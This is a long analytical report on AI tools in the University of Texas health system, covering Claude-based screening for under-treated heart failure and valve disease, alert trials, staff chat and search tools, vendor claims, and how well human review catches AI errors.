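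UTMB could estimate recall with fairly little effort by asking cardiologists to review a random sample of patients the software did not flag. The first column has 13,200 such patients, and a sample of 200 would contain about nine with a gap. That would put recall between 83% and 95%, which is precise enough to be useful. The same method fails for the rare condition, because 200 unflagged charts would almost certainly contain no missed case. For severe valve disease, the hospital could instead start from the heart-scan laboratory's measurements and count how many of the patients with severe narrowing had reached the list. Neither UTMB nor Qualified Health has published either kind of check.

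### Validation and the choice of Claude

Qualified Health describes a sensible process for testing its software. According to Anthropic, each deployment goes through testing on historical data, automated evaluations, structured review by physicians and a controlled rollout before wider use. Fierce Healthcare reported that Waymo, Google's self-driving business, bought Norden's earlier algorithm-safety company, TrustworthyAI.

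Back-testing means running the software on old records and comparing the output with what is already known. For instance, the company could take charts as they stood in early 2025 and check whether the software flags patients whose doctors later added a missing drug. This test is useful, but the system is also supposed to find patients whose gaps nobody ever noticed. Their charts contain no later correction, so a back-test could count them as false alarms unless a physician reread the charts.

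Automated evaluations can cover many more cases, for example by comparing the kidney results Claude extracts with values in the laboratory system. They work best for facts with a known answer, but a physician usually has to judge whether a doctor was right to withhold spironolactone. A controlled rollout can then show how often cardiologists reject suggestions in ordinary work.

Qualified Health hasn't published results, sample sizes, error rates or pass marks for any of these stages for UTMB, or described a problem it found and fixed through testing. On its website, the company advertises logs of every prompt, action and output, and continuous monitoring for hallucinations (facts the model invents) and for changes in performance over time. If cardiologists record their decisions in the platform, the company could calculate precision for each criterion from its own logs, and presumably has.

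More open testing of AI for heart failure is planned. The Duke Clinical Research Institute will lead a national consortium to rigorously test AI agents for the condition, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*. PaidTrials' *Large Language Model-Generated Messages to Improve Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure* lists another group's planned trial of messages written by language models to prompt better drug treatment.

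Qualified Health chose Claude after comparing several models on how accurately they extracted clinical information, how often they invented facts and how well they cited the record. Norden said Claude did best on all three, and that Anthropic's work on safety was also an important factor. Qualified Health hasn't named the other models or released any scores. It announced the investment from Menlo's Anthropic-linked fund only in March, after the system had gone live.

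The cancer registry study by Fuchs and colleagues gives Norden's claim some independent support, since Claude was narrowly the best model in it. But even the best models handled dates poorly, and UTMB's software needs dates to pick the latest kidney result or tell whether 90 days have passed since a diagnosis. Laboratory results have reliable timestamps, so the problem is likely to be worst for information found only in the notes, such as when a patient first became breathless or why someone stopped a drug.

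## Whether flagging missed treatment changes care

A patient benefits from UTMB's list only if a clinician acts on it. Neither UTMB nor Qualified Health appears to have published how many listed patients started a drug, received a new valve or stayed out of hospital. The best evidence comes from trials elsewhere, in which researchers told some clinicians about missed treatment and left others to work as usual. The two closest to UTMB's work are PROMPT-HF, on heart failure drugs, and DETECT AS, on a narrowed heart valve. Their alerts applied fixed rules, rather than language models, to data such as scan measurements and prescriptions, so the trials test only what happens after software has found a missed treatment.

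### Alerts about heart failure drugs

PROMPT-HF ran at Yale New Haven Health, in Connecticut, from April to October 2021. According to the American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial* (2022), the researchers selected the 100 clinicians who saw the most outpatients with a reduced ejection fraction and randomly chose which would receive alerts. Their 1,310 patients were all missing at least one of the four recommended drug classes. When clinicians in the alert group opened the ordering screen, they saw the patient's ejection fraction, blood pressure, potassium and kidney results, along with the missing classes highlighted and a link to an order form for them.

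Within 30 days, 25.7% of patients in the alert group had a new drug class added to their treatment, compared with 18.7% in the other group (relative risk 1.41, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.93). That is one extra patient for every 14 whose clinician saw an alert. When dose increases are included, the figures are 36.2% and 26.2%, or one extra patient in ten.

The 18.7% is a reason to be cautious about future results from UTMB, because almost three-quarters of the improvement in the alert group would probably have happened without alerts. If UTMB announced that a quarter of its listed patients had started a new drug, the software might account for only a small part of that. It might also account for more than the Yale alerts did, since UTMB is looking for patients whom nobody was about to treat.

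PROMPT-HF did not show that patients became healthier. Emergency visits and hospital admissions were the same in both groups, though 30 days is too short to expect much difference. Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, had "no question" that wider use would bring dramatic improvements in survival, according to the American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF* (2022). The drugs save lives, but seven extra prescriptions per 100 patients seem unlikely to improve survival dramatically. The trial covered only one health system and only clinicians who often treat heart failure. AstraZeneca, which sells an SGLT2 inhibitor, paid for the trial and employed three of its authors, according to I.M. Matters' *EHR alerts may help boost guideline-directed therapy for heart failure* (2022).

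A similar alert for hospital inpatients made no difference in PROMPT-AHF, a trial with 1,012 patients. By discharge, 34% of each group had been prescribed an additional class of drug. Gautam, GC and colleagues (2026) reviewed this trial and five others in *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration*. One of the five, BETTER CARE-HF, randomly assigned cardiologists to receive an alert during each visit, a separate message listing eligible patients, or neither. The message was similar to UTMB's list. All the patients were eligible to start an MRA, the class that includes spironolactone.

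| What clinicians received | Patients | Started an MRA |
|---|---|---|
| Alert during the visit | 755 | 29.7% |
| Message listing patients | 812 | 15.6% |
| Neither | 644 | 11.6% |

The alert added 18 percentage points and the list added four. An alert during a visit reaches a clinician who can prescribe at once, whereas a list creates a task for later. UTMB's arrangement may work better than those messages did, because a cardiologist checks each case and contacts the care team. But the result is still a reason to deliver the cardiologist's advice just before the patient's next appointment.

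Gautam and colleagues conclude that alerts alone appear less effective than programmes in which staff repeatedly adjust a patient's drugs. Their six trials don't include PROMPT-HF, which would have made alerts look somewhat better, but the difference between the two approaches is large enough that the conclusion would probably still hold.

### Notices about a narrowed valve

The evidence is stronger for aortic stenosis. *Electronic Provider Notification to Facilitate the Recognition and Management* (Tanguturi, Abou-Karam and Cheng, 2025) describes DETECT AS, which enrolled 285 clinicians at one academic health system between March 2022 and November 2023. Each had ordered a heart scan that suggested severe stenosis, with a valve opening of 1 cm² or less. Half received a notice of the finding, with the guideline's advice for that patient. The notices went out within a week of the scan, according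 to *Electronic Alerts Improve Treatment Rates of Valvular Heart Disease* (Krigel, 2025).

Of the 939 patients, 48.2% of those in the notice group received a new valve within a year, compared with 37.2% of those in the other group. Among patients with symptoms, the figures were 60.7% and 46.5%. The effect was largest for women and people over 80. A notice may have more effect in valve disease than in heart failure because one referral can lead to a definitive treatment, while heart failure drugs need months of adjustment. Also, many of the clinicians who order these scans are not cardiologists and may not recognise what the measurements mean.

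Tanguturi and colleagues also report that, over the first year, patients in the notice group lived an average of 12 days longer, and those with symptoms 23 days longer. The 23-day gain is probably too large to take at face value. About half of patients with untreated symptoms die within two years, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Tempus AI Study Shows AI Alerts Improve Heart Valve Disease Treatment Rates*. If those deaths occur at a steady rate, the average untreated patient loses about 57 days of the first year. The notices led to new valves for about 14 extra patients in every 100 with symptoms, so even if surgery immediately removed all the risk, the average gain would be about eight days. Faster operations, closer follow-up and chance may each explain some of the rest.

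DETECT AS did not test whether patients felt better. Some of its researchers also have financial ties to valve makers. Elmariah has received research grants from Edwards Lifesciences and Medtronic, and Tanguturi co-leads a project that Edwards funds, according to Mass General Brigham's *Notifications Improve Treatment for Valvular Heart Disease*.

A larger trial, ALERT, has since found a smaller effect in the same direction. Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues describe it in *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* (2026). They randomised 765 clinicians across 35 hospitals. Within 90 days, 13.4% of patients in the alert group had a valve procedure, compared with 9.6% in the other group. The increase was clear for aortic stenosis but not for mitral regurgitation, a leak in another valve. The software used natural language processing to extract findings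 from the record, then applied fixed thresholds and sent doubtful cases to a person. Medtronic funded the trial, and Tempus AI, which makes the software, sponsored it.

### Is a third of patients a lot?

UTMB's figure of "as many as a third" of heart failure patients with room for better treatment is low compared with older registries. In CHAMP-HF, a registry of outpatients, a third of eligible patients were not on a beta blocker and two-thirds were not on an MRA, according to Gautam and colleagues. In REPORT-HF, an international registry, only 34% of patients were taking all three then-recommended drug classes six months after leaving hospital.

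Prescriptions for all four classes have since risen, according to 2020 to 2024 data from Truveta, a health data company. Of the 1,720 patients with a reduced ejection fraction in the OPTIPHARM-HF registry, 24.6% lacked an SGLT2 inhibitor and 18.4% lacked an MRA despite having no recorded contraindication or side effect, according to *Contemporary medical therapy for heart failure across the ejection fraction spectrum*. Depending on how much those two groups overlap, between 25% and 43% of patients lacked at least one of the two drugs with no recorded medical reason.

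UTMB's figure of a third falls within that range, so it is plausible as a count of patients missing a drug, after the software has excluded those with a good reason not to take it. It can't be a count of everyone below a target dose, because that would include almost all patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

### Language models that search for heart patients

Most recent studies of language models in this area have used them to find patients eligible for clinical trials, a task much like finding a care gap. The Cleveland Clinic tested a medically trained model on a trial for ATTR-CM, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart. The model was 96% accurate across nine groups of criteria, according to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Unlock EHR Data to Determine Trial Eligibility*. Martyn (2025) reported in *Harnessing Tech For GDMT Optimization And Readmission Reduction* that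 the model narrowed about 1,500 patients to 30 matches, seven of whom enrolled.

The model was right about 198 of 200 patients it had excluded, according to Cleveland Clinic's *AI Driven Chart Review Accurately Identifies Potential Rare Disease Trial Participants* (2026). If those 200 were typical of the roughly 1,470 patients it excluded, it missed about 15 eligible patients while finding at most 30, which would put its recall at about two-thirds or lower.

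The most encouraging result for UTMB is that 40% of the patients the model found had no heart failure specialist, compared with 7% of those found by routine screening. Reading the notes can evidently find patients whom specialists have overlooked. Martyn, who led the study, still concluded in his 2025 slides that AI chart review needed "more proof of benefit".

Models have done less well when asked to make the diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* describes a test of four systems on standardised cases from a Greek hospital. The best, ChatGPT Plus, identified heart failure with 86.5% accuracy. A system that looked up the European guideline was 77.5% accurate, hardly better than the ordinary version of ChatGPT, so access to a guideline doesn't guarantee an accurate diagnosis.

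A language model may not be necessary to find scans that show valve disease. *Comprehensive Unified Regimen for Eliminating Undiagnosed/Untreated Aortic Valve Stenosis* reports that a set of fixed rules had 100% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 95.4% specificity for severe stenosis. The 100% figure is uncertain because it is based on finding no missed cases among 200 random scans, and few of those patients would have had the disease. Even so, Claude probably adds more by reading about symptoms and refusals than by reading valve measurements.

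None of these studies measured whether doctors prescribed differently, but a trial at Mass General Brigham should. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a trial directory, a language model reads the chart and sends the cardiologist a short message in the week before a visit, and the researchers count new drugs and higher doses within 30 days. They will also count harms such as kidney injury and dangerously high potassium. Tundra Space, another directory, gives December 2027 as the completion date. In a second trial, ACT-HF, researchers plan to enroll up to 250 clinicians, give some of them AI-enabled chart review, and compare drug changes after 90 days, according to *A Pragmatic Trial Evaluating the Impact of the Anumana Clinical Decision Support*.

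### Where patients drop out

Several things have to happen before a flag benefits a patient, and modest losses at each step add up. The rates in this table are invented.

| Step | Share who continue | Patients left of 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist confirms the gap | 79% | 790 |
| Care team reaches the patient | 80% | 632 |
| Patient comes to a visit | 80% | 506 |
| Clinician prescribes the drug | 50% | 253 |
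| Patient fills the prescription and keeps taking it | 75% | 190 |

In practice, a programme can lose most of the patients it identifies before they join. *Improving implementation of evidence‐based therapies for heart failure* describes a programme at one centre that adjusted heart failure drugs by telephone. A search of health records found 1,131 patients for it, but their own physicians excluded 73% of them, and only 19% took part. Among those who joined, beta blocker use rose from 77% to 92% in three months.

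Clinicians also often postpone acting on alerts. In PROMPT-HF, they accepted 25% of the alerts, rejected 14% because the patient didn't meet the criteria, and said they would deal with 48% later. Some had good reasons to refuse, such as the patient's low blood pressure, kidney trouble or preferences. Cost can also keep a patient from filling a prescription, which a hospital would miss if it counted only the prescriptions written. Cost is a particular concern in Texas, where about one person in six has no insurance.

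Some valve patients also drop out before treatment. Even with the notices in DETECT AS, 39% of patients with symptoms had no new valve after a year. Some will have declined the procedure or been too frail for it, but delay is dangerous for the others. *Beyond Referral* (Spetko and Strom, 2026) cites research in which the relative risk of death rose by 2% for each week on the waiting list.

### More names for busy cardiologists

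One objection is that longer lists create work for cardiologists, who are already scarce. AJMC's *Tailored EHR Alerts Fail to Improve Acute HF Medication Prescription at Discharge* reports that the PROMPT-AHF researchers blamed a "largely unregulated increase in alerts" and wanted hospitals to test alerts in randomised trials before adopting them widely, partly to reduce burnout.

McCaffrey replies that the software checks drug treatment across a whole population, which he told Anthropic isn't feasible by hand because "we don't have the clinician bandwidth for that". He is right that a cardiologist with an hour to spare will find more missed treatment in a screened list than in random charts. But if clinicians weren't doing this review before, the software doesn't save them any time, and every patient it flags adds work.

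Checking charts may also be the smaller part of that work. Checking 7,500 charts at ten minutes each would take 1,250 hours. If half of those patients each needed three 20-minute appointments to start a drug and raise the dose, the appointments would take 3,750 hours.

Nurses and pharmacists could do much of this. In a small trial at rural Indian Health Service clinics, staff adjusted treatment by telephone while patients measured their blood pressure at home. Patients filled prescriptions for an additional drug class in 66% of periods with this service and 13% of periods without it. At the Cleveland Clinic, a remote team of pharmacists needed little of a cardiologist's time, and clinicians accepted 77% of its recommendations, according to Martyn. UTMB would probably get more from its list by paying for a team like that than by lengthening the list.

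### A trial UTMB could run

UTMB could find out whether its list works by randomising clinics. The software would screen every clinic's patients, but at first only half the clinics would receive their lists. The hospital would compare all flagged patients in both groups, including those nobody contacted, on filled prescriptions after 90 days, admissions and deaths after a year, and harms such as kidney injury. Since cardiologists can't review thousands of names at once, choosing at random which clinics go first wouldn't reduce the number of patients they help. Severe aortic stenosis should be an exception, because withholding those names would be hard to justify after DETECT AS and ALERT.

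UTMB probably has enough patients to measure the effect on prescribing. A trial needs about 550 patients in each group to detect a rise from 19% to 26%, as in PROMPT-HF, with 80% power. It would perhaps need twice that number because patients at the same clinic tend to receive similar care.

An effect on hospital admissions would be much harder to detect. Suppose a quarter of the flagged patients are admitted each year, and starting a new drug cuts a patient's risk of admission by a quarter. If the lists lead to seven extra patients in 100 starting a drug, the share admitted falls only from 25% to about 24.6%, and the trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group. If a follow-up team raised the number of extra patients starting a drug to 30 in 100, about 8,000 in each group would be enough, before allowing for patients at the same clinic receiving similar care. UTMB might not have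 that many eligible patients, but the UT System's hospitals together might.

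## The wider rollout across the University of Texas System

The heart screening at UTMB is part of a larger programme called UT REAL Health AI, in which "REAL" stands for Research, Engineering, and Application Laboratory. The programme's most visible product for most staff is a chat assistant, since only a few cardiologists use the list of heart patients.

### The programme and its money

The UT Health Intelligence Platform, another systemwide programme, set up UT REAL Health AI as a working group in 2023. The group submitted a proposal to the university's Board of Regents and the Texas Legislature in late 2024, according to UT System's *AI in Healthcare*. The proposal led to $25 million in funding. The UT System (2025) announced that the money would support an inventory of AI models, a protected platform for testing generative AI, secure labs for evaluating models, computing resources and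 new staff.

Peter McCaffrey, UTMB's chief digital and AI officer, chairs the programme, and Nyma Shah of MD Anderson Cancer Center is its executive director. The steering committee has nine members, seven from six of the health institutions and two from the UT System's own offices. The UT System lists no committee members from UT Tyler or UT Rio Grande Valley, although both take part in projects the programme funds.

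McCaffrey also speaks for the heart project in Anthropic's customer story and endorses the product on Qualified Health's website. Much of the public praise from Texas therefore comes from one official whose own hospital was an early customer. This isn't improper, and someone who has run the tools in a hospital is a natural choice to lead their adoption elsewhere. The UT System doesn't appear to have explained how it chose Qualified Health or how much it pays.

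UT System's *UT REAL Health AI Launch* describes four workgroups that do much of the programme's work. One runs pilot projects, one trains staff and one assesses how ready each institution is to use AI. The fourth, on model management, is supposed to produce validation reports and a framework for continuous monitoring. This group would be the obvious one to check how many patients the heart screening misses, but no validation report on the screening system appears to be public.

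The programme also pays for projects outside the Qualified Health partnership. UT System's *UT REAL Health AI Pilot Program Phase I* describes 12 awards, chosen from 120 submissions and worth more than $3.6 million in total. None of the descriptions mentions Qualified Health or Claude, but two of the projects cover similar ground to the systems from Carta and Qualified Health:

- UT Southwestern received up to $500,000 to automate registry abstraction with software that estimates its own uncertainty. Claude did this poorly in Carta's heart study, where it rarely declined to answer the timing questions it often got wrong.
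- Another team will bring software that screens patients for clinical trials to UTMB and UT Health San Antonio. UT Southwestern had already validated it on nearly 40,000 patients, a more specific statement than either company has made about the heart screening.

Qualified Health's plan for the UT System also includes automating chart abstraction, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UT health system to deploy generative AI enterprisewide*. The UT System is therefore backing at least two approaches to the same task, a sensible choice while nobody knows which works better.

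### A chat assistant for staff

The assistant, Qualified Chat, works much like ChatGPT. Employees type a question or attach a document. Qualified Health's *Qualified Chat Training* (2026), a set of slides that UTHealth Houston has posted online, explains that the software sends each question to whichever Google, Anthropic or OpenAI model should answer it best. Users can also pick a model themselves. The models run through private connections, and their makers don't keep the data or train on it.

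UTMB had protected chat well before the January announcements. McCaffrey reported 14,000 users in his May 2025 slides, and Norden later said Qualified Health had given all 15,000 UTMB employees access to its tools "within a matter of weeks". Anyone with a UTMB email address can use Qualified Chat at no extra charge. Departments have to pay for Microsoft's Copilot, another chat assistant that UTMB Health allows for patient data, so staff have a reason to try Qualified Chat first.

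UTHealth Houston opened the assistant to students and trainees as well as faculty and staff on 20 February 2026. It suggests using the assistant to draft documents, plan budgets and summarise long articles, and offers a recorded training session. In the session's slides, staff are taught to give the model a role, instructions, context, constraints and examples. Under the rules in the slides, staff may not base clinical decisions on unverified output, and clinicians are responsible for how they use it.

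In February the assistant could not yet read a patient's chart in Epic, the hospital's EHR software. Qualified Health said it was still testing how this access would affect security and Epic's servers, and advised staff to paste in or attach records instead. Users therefore have to choose which records the model sees. Suppose a nurse asks for a summary of a patient's kidney problems and pastes in the three latest notes. If the note about spironolactone and high potassium is the fourth, the summary will omit it, however good the model is. The heart screening avoids this problem because the software collects the records itself.

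The slides also include accounts from users, presumably chosen because they were favourable. In one, a physician was puzzled by an abnormal liver test until the assistant suggested an overactive thyroid, which a blood test confirmed. This use was fairly safe because a laboratory test checked the suggestion. In another, an orthopaedic surgeon had the assistant assign disability ratings from the workers' compensation guidelines. The surgeon, who knew the guidelines well, found the ratings very accurate and expected the tool to save time because most doctors don't know the guidelines as well. Those doctors would also be less likely to notice a wrong rating.

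### Web search inside the protected system

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so on its own it can't supply a drug warning issued last week. Web search can, but it may send private details out of the hospital. For example, a doctor might ask whether a 68-year-old woman from Galveston with failing kidneys and a potassium of 5.9 can take a newly approved drug. If the assistant passes that question to an ordinary search engine, the engine's owner receives her age, town and illness.

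Hospitals can forbid staff to search with patient details, but such rules are easy to break by accident. Under UTMB's instructions for Copilot, for example, employees must select "Work" instead of "Web" and also switch off web search in a menu before entering patient data. Someone in a hurry could miss the second step.

In February, Qualified Chat's web search also did not meet HIPAA's requirements. According to the training slides, a replacement due in the second quarter would use a private index of the web, so that Google and Bing would not receive the queries. On 15 April, UTMB Health announced web search that staff could use within its protected system. This is probably the replacement, although the announcement doesn't explain how it works.

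UTMB expects staff to use it for clinical guidelines, Food and Drug Administration safety notices, changes in insurers' policies and public health advisories. Previously, staff often had to leave the protected system and open a consumer browser to find this information. The answers include citations, which matter because the newest source may not be the right one. For example, a doctor who asks for the newest heart failure guideline might get the European one from August, which American practice hasn't adopted, but the citation would at least show which guideline it was.

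UTMB called itself the first academic health system to offer this kind of search at enterprise scale. The claim is hard to check and not very important. It would be more useful to know how often the search finds the right document, but UTMB hasn't published that.

### 130,000 with access, "thousands" of users

UTMB announced its web search tool with "the intention to extend" it to more than 130,000 clinicians and staff across the UT System. In the same announcement, UTMB wrote that the secure chat assistant was already in place across the system's health institutions.

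In Anthropic's advertisement on Axios, Norden said that there were "thousands of users" across the UT System and that over 130,000 employees were "getting access". If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, users would be about 1.5% to 8% of those employees. Norden may have been speaking loosely, and the true figure could be in the tens of thousands, but he gave no reason to think that most of the 130,000 use the tools.

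McCaffrey's endorsement on Qualified Health's website refers to "15,000 users", which is the number of people UTMB employs, according to Norden. A hospital's employees are very unlikely to all use a chat assistant, so the figure is almost certainly the number of accounts rather than the number of people who use the product. The same is probably true of Qualified Health's total of more than 500,000 users.

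Access is still an achievement, because staff aren't allowed to use a tool their hospital hasn't approved, and some would otherwise paste patient details into a consumer chatbot. But the benefit depends on how many people use the tool regularly and what they use it for. Qualified Health advertises that it logs every prompt, so it must be able to count weekly users at each institution. Neither the company nor the UT System has published that count.

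### Five more specialties by the end of 2026

On 21 January, Qualified Health announced that the platform was expanding across the UT System and that, by the end of 2026, new deployments would identify eligible patients in primary care, vascular medicine, gastroenterology, rheumatology and neurology. With less than a month left in the year, neither the company nor the UT System appears to have announced that any of the five is live. Anthropic's customer story still described the deployments as planned in early December.

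*Success Stories*, the UT System's list of news from the UT Health Intelligence Platform, also had nothing about the new screening up to July. *Insights*, Qualified Health's news page, had no announcement of it as of June. The UT System's programme for an October symposium on health AI included the company's chief medical officer, Kedar Mate, in a session on AI's financial value, but listed no session on screening in new specialties.

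The table compares the main plans with what was public by early December.

| Plan | Deadline | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chat at the UT health institutions | 2026 | In place, according to UTMB in April |
| Web search across the UT System | None given | Live at UTMB; no second site announced |
| Heart screening beyond UTMB | None given | No second hospital named |
| Screening in five more specialties | End of 2026 | No launch announced |
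| Three priority uses of AI | 2026 | On the programme's roadmap; no launch reported |
| Inventory of AI tools across the system | 2026 | On the programme's roadmap; no completion reported |

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the expansion hasn't begun. UTMB waited six months to announce another AI tool, OpenEvidence, which had gone live in March, so it could already be screening patients in a second specialty. But Qualified Health publicised the cardiology launch while its results were still very early, and it would have an obvious commercial reason to announce five more launches. Most likely, the expansion is late, or some of it has begun on a small scale.

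Anthropic describes cardiology as a deliberate first choice because it has well-established diagnostic criteria, clear guidelines and proven treatments. The other specialties vary in how well they fit that description, so a delay would be unsurprising. As examples of patients the system could find next, McCaffrey mentioned one with an aneurysm "that's never been flagged" and one with early cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver.

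The aneurysm should be the easier of the two. A radiologist might measure a 4.6 cm bulge in the main abdominal artery on a scan ordered for kidney stones and mention it in the last line of the report. The software has to find that line and check whether anyone arranged a follow-up scan, which is a good task for a language model.

Early cirrhosis often causes no symptoms, so Claude may find little evidence of it in the notes. Doctors commonly estimate the risk of scarring with the FIB-4 score, which is (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT), where AST and ALT are liver enzymes in the blood. A 61-year-old with an AST of 58, an ALT of 44 and a platelet count of 142 scores about 3.8, high enough to justify further tests. Ordinary software can calculate the score from age and laboratory results. Claude might help by finding patients who already have a liver specialist or another explanation for the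 abnormal results, but most of the screening would rely on the score. Rheumatology and neurology may be harder still, because many of their diagnoses depend on symptoms and a doctor's examination.

The UT System plans to evaluate the pilot projects and report to the Legislature in 2027. The report could answer many of the open questions if it included the launch date and the number of patients screened, flagged and treated for each specialty.

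### OpenEvidence and UTMB's other suppliers

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that answers clinical questions with citations to journals and guidelines. It is free for physicians, and the company says roughly 65% of US physicians used it in April, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*. UTMB built it into its EHR in March 2026, a month before the web search from Qualified Health and Anthropic launched. Clinicians open it from the patient's record with their usual UTMB login.

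More than half of UTMB's clinicians actively use the tool, according to UTMB Health's *UTMB brings evidence-based AI to clinicians* (2026). McCaffrey attributed the growth since March to putting useful AI where clinicians already work. That is plausible, but many of them were probably already using the free version, given its popularity elsewhere. UTMB didn't publish the share who used OpenEvidence before March, so we don't know how building it into the record affected use. Still, no one has described the use of Qualified Chat nearly as clearly.

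Both search tools can answer a question about the current dose of a heart drug and cite a guideline. Qualified Chat's search also covers insurers' policies and other administrative matters, while OpenEvidence focuses on medical literature. A hospital may reasonably want both, but the two can give different answers to the same question, and a busy doctor will probably consult only one.

UTMB also buys AI from other companies. In January, Bunkerhill Health (2026) announced that UTMB had deployed its Carebricks platform across the whole health system. Carebricks is a platform for building AI agents that work inside live clinical and administrative software. Qualified Health also sells tools for building agents. UTMB's list of approved tools also includes two Microsoft products, Copilot and one that turns conversations with patients into notes, as well as a chat assistant that UTMB developed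 for administrative reports.

Qualified Health tells hospitals that a single platform lets them "eliminate duplicate vendors". UTMB, its most prominent customer, hasn't done so and doesn't depend on Qualified Health for all its AI. The hospital may prefer to pick the best tool for each job, or different departments may have bought different products. Qualified Chat also doesn't depend on Claude.

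The heart screening is more exposed to losing a supplier. Its criteria, combined patient profiles and cardiologists' list are all in Qualified Health's platform, and nothing published suggests that UTMB has a second supplier for it. Replacing Claude would require testing how well another model extracts the facts, while replacing Qualified Health would mean rebuilding most of the system. The risk of relying on one platform grows as more UT hospitals and specialties join, although sharing it spares each hospital the cost of connecting its records separately.

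### Qualified Health's growth

Qualified Health raised $125 million in March in a round led by the venture firm New Enterprise Associates. The funding makes it less likely that the company will fail and leave UTMB without support. Healthcare Innovation's *Qualified Health Gets More Funding, Adds Health System Customers* lists all eight UT health institutions and University of Rochester Medicine among the company's customers.

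The same article reports that Qualified Health's work at UTMB generated "more than $15 million in measurable run-rate impact" within six months. A run rate projects the current pace over a full year, so reaching $15 million a year by the sixth month would mean a gain of at most about $7.5 million by then, unless the pace had been higher earlier. Qualified Health's website advertises "$15M in value realized within six months" at an unnamed academic medical centre. If that centre is UTMB, as seems likely, the company is presenting a projection as money already gained.

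Neither version includes a breakdown of the figure. Spread over 15,000 employees, $15 million is $1,000 each. At $50 an hour, that is 20 hours a year, or less than half an hour a week, so a hospital could reach the total just by assigning a dollar value to saved time. But saved time lowers a hospital's costs only if the hospital pays for fewer hours. Otherwise, the benefit is extra work done or less overtime. The total could also include new revenue, such as from more complete billing. McCaffrey said that the return on investment had "already exceeded expectations", but outsiders can't calculate the return without knowing the cost of the contract.

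## Human review, privacy and the law in both deployments

Carta and Qualified Health both answer worries about Claude's mistakes by pointing to the people who check its work. Qualified Health's Justin Norden told Anthropic that clinicians validate the output directly against the source data. Carta cites a survey of hospital leaders in its release *Healthcare Leaders Reject Autonomous AI, Favor Hybrid Intelligence for Accuracy and Trust* (2025), in which 75% of respondents relied on human validation and 62.5% named misinterpreted data as the top risk of unsupervised AI. The release doesn't give the number of respondents, but every percentage in it is a multiple of 12.5, so there may have been as few as eight.

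How much human review protects patients and data depends on what the reviewer sees and how carefully the reviewer checks it.

### What each reviewer can catch

The table compares what an abstractor can catch in Lighthouse's cited drafts with what a cardiologist can catch from UTMB's pre-screened list.

| Claude's mistake | Abstractor using Lighthouse | Cardiologist at UTMB |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a value in a cited note | Can catch it by opening the note | Can catch it if the patient is on the list |
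| Cites a real value from the wrong time | Can catch it by checking the dates | Can catch it if the patient is on the list |
| Flags a patient who needs no change | Doesn't arise | Can catch it by reviewing the case |
| Never receives the decisive note | Has to search the chart independently | Has to search the chart independently |
| Leaves out a patient who needs treatment | Doesn't arise, since every case gets a review | Has no prompt to look |

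Abstractors are limited mainly by time. Answering the 150 questions in a surgical case in 15 to 22 minutes leaves six to nine seconds per question. Many answers, such as a date of birth, need only a glance, so an experienced abstractor can spend most of the time on the difficult ones. But nobody could open 150 citations and read the surrounding notes at that pace.

The cardiologist can bring more judgement to each case and may decide that a treatment is unwise even when every fact on the screen is correct. But this review doesn't help patients who aren't on the list. They are no worse off than before if doctors keep looking for missed treatment themselves, though some could be if doctors come to assume that the list is complete.

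Mistakes that get past review also have different consequences in the two deployments. A wrong registry entry distorts a hospital's statistics but doesn't directly change the patient's treatment, whereas a wrong suggestion about spironolactone could put someone in hospital.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the most direct recent test, a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate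 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with the unmodified advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected scores only on the other three cases, those scores fell by about 28 points.

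Claude is wrong much less than half the time, but rarer errors could be harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An abstractor who has just accepted 30 good drafts in a row has similar reason to trust the next one.

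Participants in another study edited drafts, which is closer to what an abstractor does. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Three-quarters of them considered the drafts safe.

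Abstractors may well do better than this, since checking charts is their main job and auditors later score their work. Carta could find out by planting known errors in a small share of drafts, counting how many the abstractors correct, and then restoring the right answers. UTMB could likewise add a few patients with no missed treatment to the cardiologists' list. Neither has published such a test.

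At least one randomised study has examined people who review charts. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a comparison of human reviewers, AI alone, and the two together on hundreds of real patient records. Reviewers with AI were the most accurate, while AI alone was less accurate than people. The researchers also identified areas where relying too much on the AI could introduce bias. Mendel.ai funded the study, though the institute says the company had no role in the design or analysis.

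The AI did not significantly reduce the time these reviewers needed, possibly because careful checking uses up most of the time a draft saves. But at Mount Sinai, Neuse and colleagues found large gains in both speed and accuracy, so hospitals don't always have to choose between them. This is perhaps partly because their model seldom invented facts, giving a value where the reference data had none in only 1.2% of cases.

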